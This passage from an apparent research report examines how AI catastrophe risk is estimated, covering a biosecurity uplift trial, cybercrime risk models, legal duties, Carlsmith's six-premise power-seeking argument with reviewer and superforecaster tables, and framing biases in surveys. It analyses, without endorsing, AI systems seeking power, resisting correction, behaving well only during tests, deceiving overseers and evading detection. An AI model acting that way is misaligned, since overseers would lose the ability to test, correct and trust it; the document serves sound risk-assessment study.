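|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so the typical forecaster had predicted a benefit from AI that the trial did not find. The typical forecaster had also overestimated the success rate with AI by a factor of five. Yet when 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

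This small change is reasonable if novices with AI account for only part of the risk. Although the question was fairly specific, its definition of "human-caused" covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as misuse, so someone who worried mainly about leaks had little reason to change their estimate after a trial of novices. The trial also tested models that are now well behind the best, so it does not show how much today's models would help.

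Before the trial, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower afterwards, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the new evidence.

None of these figures is a probability of existential catastrophe. An annual risk of 1.5% sustained for ten years would give about a 14% chance of at least one epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Someone who thinks one in 1,000 such epidemics would end in existential catastrophe would put that risk at 0.014%, and someone who thinks one in 20 would put it at 0.7%. Two people could therefore accept every number in the study and still disagree by a factor of 50, because neither past cases nor laboratory trials can establish how often such epidemics would end in existential catastrophe.

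### Dependence, structure and validation

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts for a workshop on the unsolved problems of such models. One problem is that the factors affect each other. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five factors give ten pairs and ten factors give 45. Most current models avoid the problem by treating the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

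In the invented example above, the second expert expected AI to double the chance of success and the damage to reach $20 million. If the higher profits also attracted twice as many criminal groups, the damage would be $40 million. If companies instead responded with better defences that brought the chance of success back to 5%, the damage would stay at $10 million. SaferAI's models hold defences constant. The team could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link is, and poor estimates might make the result less accurate.

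The participants also did not agree on what form a model should take. Researchers might use fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or several other structures, and the results are hard to compare if two groups model the same attack differently. Many participants expected the field to need several models. Two models could give very different estimates of annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and that ranking might be all that someone choosing between the safeguards needs to know.

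*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network to help set thresholds based on the probability of harm, so that crossing one could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. AI companies already publish thresholds at which they promise extra precautions, but most describe what a model can do in terms such as "meaningful uplift", which people can interpret differently. The proposed network would combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences, and the paper illustrates it with fraudulent emails.

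Including defences makes the network more realistic than SaferAI's models in one respect, but it also requires more estimates. An event with five possible yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Workshop participants doubted that such detail was worthwhile with such poor data, since it could make the results look more accurate than they are.

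Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened. SaferAI has not yet checked even its cybercrime models against real incidents. Victims often keep attacks secret, and records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of a model through controlled trials, much as Active Site did. Such trials would still miss any scenario nobody had thought to model, so the participants thought many current estimates might best be read as lower bounds.

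### What the law requires

Despite these weaknesses, AI companies have legal reasons to estimate risks separately. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats four areas as systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories commit to modelling and estimating these risks with "state of the art" methods, though Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify which methods qualify.

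California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have safety plans for severe harms such as automated crime and AI-assisted biological weapons.

A company could not meet these duties by reporting a p(doom) of 10%. That figure would not show whether the company had examined cyberattacks. It would also describe the wrong event, because p(doom) usually covers everyone's AI systems and counts only disasters far larger than 50 deaths.

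The form of a separate estimate also matters. Suppose one type of crime causes $1 billion of damage a year through thousands of small frauds, while another has a 10% annual chance of causing $10 billion at once. Both have an expected annual damage of $1 billion, but only the second involves a single event above California's threshold. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that companies' safety plans typically focus on single large events, although cybercrime causes damage through many smaller ones.

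*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to what such a threshold requires. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that at least one attack by a self-spreading program would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had given many moderately skilled attackers the abilities of elite ones.

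### Why loss of control is different

The European Code also covers loss of control, and Murray and colleagues intended their method to work for it. But the method measures what AI adds to a baseline without AI. Without AI there is no system to lose control of, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The team has a similar problem with entirely new kinds of cybercrime, but it can compare those with older crimes.

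The other factors are also hard to define for loss of control. A criminal group is one attacker, but a misaligned AI system might run as a million copies. Counting the copies as a million independent attackers would be a mistake if they all had the same flaw. Cybersecurity experts have a standard list of attack stages drawn from real cases, but nobody has an equivalent list for loss of control.

Researchers can still measure some parts, such as how often an AI system gets past a safeguard when instructed to. It is much harder to estimate how often a system would try without being told to, particularly if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Using language models as experts would add to the difficulty, because the answers would come from the same kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question.

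In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI said it was taking a "very different", more qualitative approach to loss of control. A company that did the same might publish a dollar figure for ransomware but only a written description of how it could lose control of its systems. Anyone who added up the published figures would then miss most of the risk that worries Expert A, who attributes 17% to misalignment and 2% to misuse.

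## The power-seeking argument broken into premises

There are no past catastrophes from misalignment to count, so any estimate of their probability has to start from an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith split one such argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025 (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

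The argument is about AI systems that seek power over people. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, so an AI that plans ahead has a reason to acquire them. If nobody intended the AI's goal, it also has a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up.

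### Six premises and their product

The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. In the table, "strategic AI" means a system with all these properties. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and all the premises concern events by 2070.

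| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic AI | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Strategic AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than strategic AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
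| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on forecasts of AI progress, many of them by his colleagues. He based the second on his expectation that planning and an understanding of power will be useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialized tools might do those jobs just as well.

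The third premise is that safe AI would be much harder, though not necessarily impossible, to build than a dangerous system that someone would still want to use. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of just 40%, although he thought it would be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. In practice, a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can control some of those. Tests should also catch many bad systems before release. But a system whose goals depend on being released has a reason to behave well during the tests, and a company that fears its rivals may release a system it has doubts about.

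The fourth premise requires $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thought people would probably see smaller incidents first and might respond well enough to prevent damage on that scale. The fifth premise is a much bigger step, from an expensive disaster to the permanent loss of human control. But its 40% probability applies only to futures in which the first four premises have come true, so people have already failed to prevent enormous damage.

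The sixth premise depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith uses the term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, and he thought losing power to AI systems by accident would almost certainly qualify.

Carlsmith had limited confidence in the 5% estimate. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were, like him, unusually concerned about it. The product is a lower bound even for this one pathway, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if someone released a dangerous system by mistake. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

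### What the estimate leaves out

Carlsmith's figure covers only part of one pathway, though people often quote it as his p(doom). He explicitly excluded cases in which AI gives the wrong people power and cases in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. The estimate therefore leaves out a terrorist's engineered virus and a war that an AI arms race makes more likely. Competition matters in his argument mainly because it might lead people to use AI systems they should not trust.

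Expert B's total of about 20% included only 1% for misalignment, so B would have to answer Carlsmith's question with 1% or less. A reader who mistook that answer for B's total would think B was hardly worried about AI.

Eli Lifland, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, put the chance of the catastrophe it describes at 30%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at about 35% to 40%. Other routes therefore added about 5 to 10 percentage points to his total, but they could add far more for someone more concerned about misuse.

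### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate from 5% to above 10%. He explained the change the following year in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had given strategic AI a 65% chance of becoming feasible, and he noticed that an overall risk of 5% therefore implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. He was in effect predicting that he would one day face machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that humanity would be fine, when he expected to be much more frightened than that.

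Predicting a change in one's own probability can be inconsistent, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later. Someone who assigns a probability of 5% cannot consistently think they will more likely than not raise it to 10%, because the average would be above 5% even if they dropped to zero in every other case.

This is a weaker reason than a new discovery about AI would have been. Carlsmith acknowledges that fear can mislead, as when someone with a phobia of flying becomes convinced mid-flight that the plane will crash. He decided to trust his future self anyway, because that self will have seen technology he has not. He also wondered whether he had received enough bad news since 2021 to justify doubling his estimate, and concluded that his first estimate might have been wrong.

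Carlsmith has not published new numbers for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about. *Summary: Existential risk from power-seeking AI* describes a shorter version of his argument, which has three steps and still ends above 10%. If the first premise stayed at 65%, the other five would now have to multiply to more than 15%, up from about 8%. He could have reached that figure by becoming more pessimistic about building safe AI, about society's response, or both. Anyone who uses his original six numbers today is using an estimate he has given up.

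### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, published with permission, and a table of the reviewers' probabilities. The columns below follow the order of the premises.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe AI much harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
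|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
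| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | none | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | | | over 77% |

The reviewers' totals range from one in five million to more than three in four, with a median just under 3%. The reviewers were invited, not sampled from any profession, so the median isn't a reliable measure of what experts in general believe.

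Soares, of MIRI, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number much too low. He expected society to respond so incompetently that people would fail even if safe AI were not especially hard to build. Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. He thought Carlsmith had not made a strong enough positive case that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that people could lose power permanently. Yet he thought strategic AI was more likely to become feasible than Carlsmith did. According to Carlsmith's later essay, Thorstad now considers even his own total too high and doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.

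The probabilities in a row don't always multiply to the stated total. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the total at 65%. He was among the reviewers who worried that long chains of premises push estimates down. The second anonymous reviewer may have misunderstood the sixth premise, so their answer of "far below 0.1%" for that premise might not reflect a disagreement.

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both gave a total of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought strategic AI was unlikely by 2070 but would be very dangerous if people built it and it was hard to make safe. The anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, was almost sure it would become feasible and thought safe versions would probably be much harder to build, but expected people to learn from early failures before one caused $1 trillion of damage.

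Suppose both become certain that strategic AI is feasible and keep their other answers the same. Wallace's remaining figures multiply to about 17% (he gave none for the sixth premise) and the engineer's to about 2.5%. They would no longer agree on 2%, even though they now agreed about feasibility.

### Measuring each premise's share of a gap

When two people's totals differ, their answers can show how much each premise contributes to the gap. Lifland's 30% is about 74 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Since each total is a product, that 74 is itself the product of six ratios, one for each premise. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

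log(total A / total B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(a₆/b₆)

The terms a₁ to a₆ are one person's answers, and b₁ to b₆ are the other's. Each premise's share of the gap is its term on the right divided by the left-hand side. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels out.

| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 18% |
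| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| 3. Safe AI much harder | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 37% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 5. Loss of power | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 5% |
| **Product** | **30%** | **0.4%** | **74** | **100%** |

The third and fifth premises account for 60% of the gap. In his comments, Garfinkel found it plausible that developers could fairly easily select for AI systems that do not seek power, which may explain the larger of these two differences. Evidence about how well training removes power-seeking, and whether the improvement lasts once people start using the system, would therefore narrow the gap more than another forecast of when strategic AI will arrive.

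Measuring in percentage points would give a less consistent answer. If Garfinkel adopted Lifland's figure for the third premise, his total would rise by less than 2 points, from 0.4% to 2%. If Lifland adopted Garfinkel's, his total would fall by 24 points, from 30% to 6%. Both changes are a factor of five, so they are equal on a logarithmic scale.

The method needs care when people disagree in both directions. Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's answers multiply to 0.5% and 0.4%, so there is hardly any gap to divide. But Aschenbrenner was much more pessimistic about the third premise and more optimistic about the fifth and sixth. The third premise's share of the gap is therefore almost 400%, offset by large negative shares for other premises. The individual ratios are more informative than the shares in such cases. It also helps to check whether each person's answers depend on one another. If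 Garfinkel came to believe that safe AI was very hard to build, he might raise his fourth and fifth figures as well, and the third premise would then matter more than the table suggests.

### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They wrote their reviews alone, then challenged each other's views as a team, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post by Carlsmith, reports the results. The last column shows the logarithmic split of the gap between his product and theirs.

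| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, median | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| 3. Safe AI much harder | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **100%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. They thought people would probably build strategic AI and have trouble making it safe, but would nearly always be able to stop it from taking over. Their answers imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI will do at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%, so they and Carlsmith disagree mostly about what would happen after that damage.

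More than a quarter of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which is largely a question of values. Two people could agree on every detail of a future ruled by AI systems and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters on that premise. If they adopted his 95%, the product of their probabilities would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.

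The superforecasters' stated total was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Medians need not multiply to the stated total, so the split above explains the gap between the two groups' products but overstates the gap between the totals they gave. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070, so some of their optimism may have depended on the deadline.

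Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards their numbers. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much a good record on short-term questions should count for a forecast about 2070. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Evidence on individual premises

When an argument is broken into premises, readers can tell which premise a piece of news bears on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of claims to compare with the evidence. One claim is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system would need to know this to behave well only during testing.

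The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could automate most jobs, decades before the deadline in Carlsmith's first premise. Evan Hubinger has acknowledged that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which bears on the third premise. Some Delphi experts cited deceptive behaviour, which bears on the third and fourth.

If the first premise were certain, Carlsmith's original product would rise only from 5% to 8%. Deceptive behaviour is harder to interpret. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean early cases in which weaker systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission. These cases are evidence that safe AI is hard to build, which raises the probability of the third premise, but they also give people time to respond, which could lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth.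 If warning shots raised Carlsmith's third figure from 40% to 60%, and the response to them cut his fourth from 65% to 43%, his total would hardly change.

Several reviewers disagreed about whether warnings would lead to effective corrections. The anonymous engineer expected that they would, Kokotajlo thought that suitable warnings might never come, and Soares thought that people would respond badly even if they did. Carlsmith saw three reasons for caution: noticing a problem does not solve it, more capable systems will be better at avoiding detection, and some companies may carry on regardless. He also pointed out that training a system not to lie may only teach it not to tell lies that people can detect. Fewer incidents could then mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at hiding problems.

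### A few dangerous worlds and many safe ones

All these products use one number per premise. "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022), by the health economist Froolow, instead uses a range of plausible values for each. He surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a similar audience. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately tell an AI to wipe out humanity.

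Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer separately for each question and multiplied the answers together. He treated each result as a possible world. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The results are skewed toward low risks because a single low probability keeps the product low, however high the others are. Suppose an argument has three premises, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. In half of the possible worlds, at least two premises are at 10%, and the risk is below 1%. In one world in eight, all three are at 90%, and the risk is 73%. The average risk is 12.5%, and the only worlds near that figure are those with a single premise at 10%, where the risk is 8%.

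Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of odds across all the simulated worlds. The ordinary mean was about 9.6%, and it is the right average if one of these worlds is real and nobody knows which, so the simulation is less reassuring than the headline suggests. The simulation is more useful as a guide to research. Low-risk and high-risk worlds call for very different policies, so Froolow recommended spending more to find out which kind is real. Apart from the step about deliberate extinction, the most informative question was whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. It was also the only question on which Froolow's self-described experts differed much from everyone else. They thought people would fail to stop such an AI about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. This question is Carlsmith's fifth premise, which also accounts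 for most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

The main objection is that Froolow treats the premises as independent. A commenter imagined one person who gives every premise 10% and another who gives every premise 99%. Multiplying the premises gives a total of one in a million for the first person and 94% for the second. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the risk is 47%. But if a computer picks each answer from either person at random, the average result is only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the first person's answers. People who are optimistic about one premise may well be optimistic about the others for the same reason, and mixing answers from different people removes that correlation.

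Froolow agreed that this was the strongest objection and tested its effect. When he multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. The results were still lopsided, but treating the premises as independent had removed almost half of the average risk. Even the corrected figures describe the spread of opinion among 42 people, which would match the real range of possibilities only if their uncertainty were well founded.

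## How breaking up a question changes the answers

Treating premises as independent distorts the total after people have answered. Splitting a question can also change the answers themselves, even when people have learned nothing new. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, illnesses and the weather, but it also applies to estimates of AI risk.

### A car that will not start

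In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start and asked them to divide 100 such failures among its branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two groups saw trees with only three of the named branches and were warned that the list was probably incomplete.

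Leaving a branch off a diagram does not change how often batteries fail, so students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated that share from the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Missing branches | "All other problems" | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
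| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems". Most of the rest went to branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, still moved only about 41% of it.

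In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list of causes can therefore distort both the total probability and each cause's share of it. If a questionnaire about AI left out structural risk, respondents might give misalignment a larger share and report a lower total, even if they would have taken structural risk seriously had it been listed.

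In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes. They may find the categories ambiguous, and count a faulty ignition as an engine problem if the tree has no ignition branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Better definitions in a survey can reduce ambiguity, but they will not help respondents think of a pathway that nobody has described.

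### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

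P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that a more detailed description usually has more support. If an event H consists of two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂, then:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Suppose someone assigns a support of 2 to "an AI catastrophe" and 8 to "no AI catastrophe". Their judged probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. If listing the four pathways raises the support for catastrophe to 3, the probability becomes 3/11, or 27%, although the list contains no new evidence.

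The result is subadditivity, meaning estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. When people estimated the likelihood of different causes of death in the United States, they gave cancer 18%, heart attacks 22% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants put the chance of death from any natural cause at 58%.

Doctors show the same pattern in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen.

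| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Sum** | **164%** |

Redelmeier's team tested whether people exaggerate whatever they have to estimate. They asked some medical students for the chance that the same patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others for the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess appeared only when the alternative combined several unnamed possibilities. A single question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe should therefore be less prone to this error than separate questions about several pathways.

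Subadditivity shows that the estimates for the parts and the whole are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The physicians' estimates for all four outcomes were higher than the frequencies in published studies, so the parts were too high. In another of the team's scenarios, the whole may have been too low. Doctors who saw two possible diagnoses for a patient's stomach pain gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Doctors who saw three more diagnoses gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, perhaps because the longer list reminded them of diseases they had overlooked. There are no published frequencies for AI catastrophe to check either kind of estimate against.

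The wording also affected decisions. In a scenario about a woman with a fever and a headache, 32% of medical students who read a list of five possible diagnoses recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read only the most harmless one. A list of pathways to an AI catastrophe could also influence which safeguards a policymaker asks for.

How far the probabilities add up to more than 100% depends on the evidence. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people one course a student had taken and asked them to judge the probability that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. The four probabilities added up to more than 100% for all but seven participants. The sums were larger when the course suited all four majors (such as statistics) than when it suited none (such as modern physics).

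News about AI can have the same effect. A new model that is better at biology, hacking and deception is evidence for several pathways at once. The sum of the separate estimates might then rise by more than the overall probability does, and a survey that asked for separate estimates before and after the news would exaggerate the change.

But splitting a question does not always raise the total probability. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found both subadditivity, where the parts sum to more than the whole, and superadditivity, where they sum to less. Support theory describes a common tendency, so it does not provide a fixed correction for a particular survey.

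### A pull towards equal shares

The number of options a question lists can also affect people's answers. In five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities were biased towards an equal split among the options listed, which they call partition dependence. They attribute this bias to people starting with the same probability for every option and then adjusting too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

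A question's wording can imply a list of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, yes and no, which pulls answers towards 1/2. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" is about the same event but suggests seven, one for each day, which pulls answers towards 1/7. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the experiments, though it was weaker than in the original study, and they found no consistent effect on choices between gambles.

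*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mixture of the evidence and a starting belief in equal shares. If a list has n options and w is the weight on equal shares, a simple version is:

stated probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × probability based on the evidence

Suppose the evidence alone would lead someone to attribute 60% of the risk to misalignment, but their answer gives 70% weight to the evidence and 30% to an equal split among the listed options. If three of the six options are forms of misalignment, an equal split gives misalignment 50%, and the person will say 57%. If the list merges those three into one, leaving four options, the equal split gives misalignment 25%, and the answer falls to about 50%.

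The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues had six options (five named scenarios and "other"), so equal shares would be 16.7% each. The mean answers for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers, and the pull toward equal shares should be strongest when confidence is low.

This suggests, but does not prove, that the list produced the averages. Almost every respondent gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so the similar averages may come from opposing views that cancel out. The five scenarios may also be about equally likely. A better test would merge the three misalignment scenarios into one for a second, randomly chosen group and see whether misalignment's share fell.

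The experts in the Delphi study may also have leaned toward an even split. Equal shares among the study's five levels of harm would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the panel's highest figure of 21.5%. But the panel put less than 10% on catastrophe for several of the 24 risks, so the experts did not simply spread their points evenly.

### Three wordings of one question

The best evidence from AI research on how wording affects answers comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, the third round of a series that began in 2016. Each participant answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

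| Cause in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the question about losing control should have been no higher than answers to the broader question without a deadline. Instead, the median was twice as high. Adding a deadline lowered the mean, as it should.

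The gap between the two means is 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 2022 survey, with 149 and 162 respondents, found a gap in the same direction. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people prefer round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%.

Support theory offers one explanation, since the narrower question names a way for the disaster to happen. The result also resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this fallacy even among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group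 estimated the chance of a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and its average estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, but adding a condition cannot make an event more likely.

The AI researchers may instead have answered different questions. Some may have read the narrower one as "If humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", and the answer to that could reasonably be higher. Others may have taken "advanced AI systems" to mean something more powerful than "AI advances", or assumed that the survey named loss of control because its designers considered it a serious danger. Nobody saw both questions, so we cannot tell from the results which of these explanations are right, but the results do show that a difference of a few points between two surveys may come from wording alone.

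Answers to another question in the survey also suggest partition dependence. Participants assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction. In separate questions about extinction or disempowerment alone, their average estimates were between 14% and 19%. Partition dependence predicts a gap in this direction, because an equal split gives each answer 20% when there are five options and 50% when the choice is yes or no. However, some people may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. The median was also 5% for most of these questions, so the gap comes mainly from respondents who gave high answers.

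Wording can matter even more outside this group. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave much lower estimates when they saw examples of the odds of other rare events.

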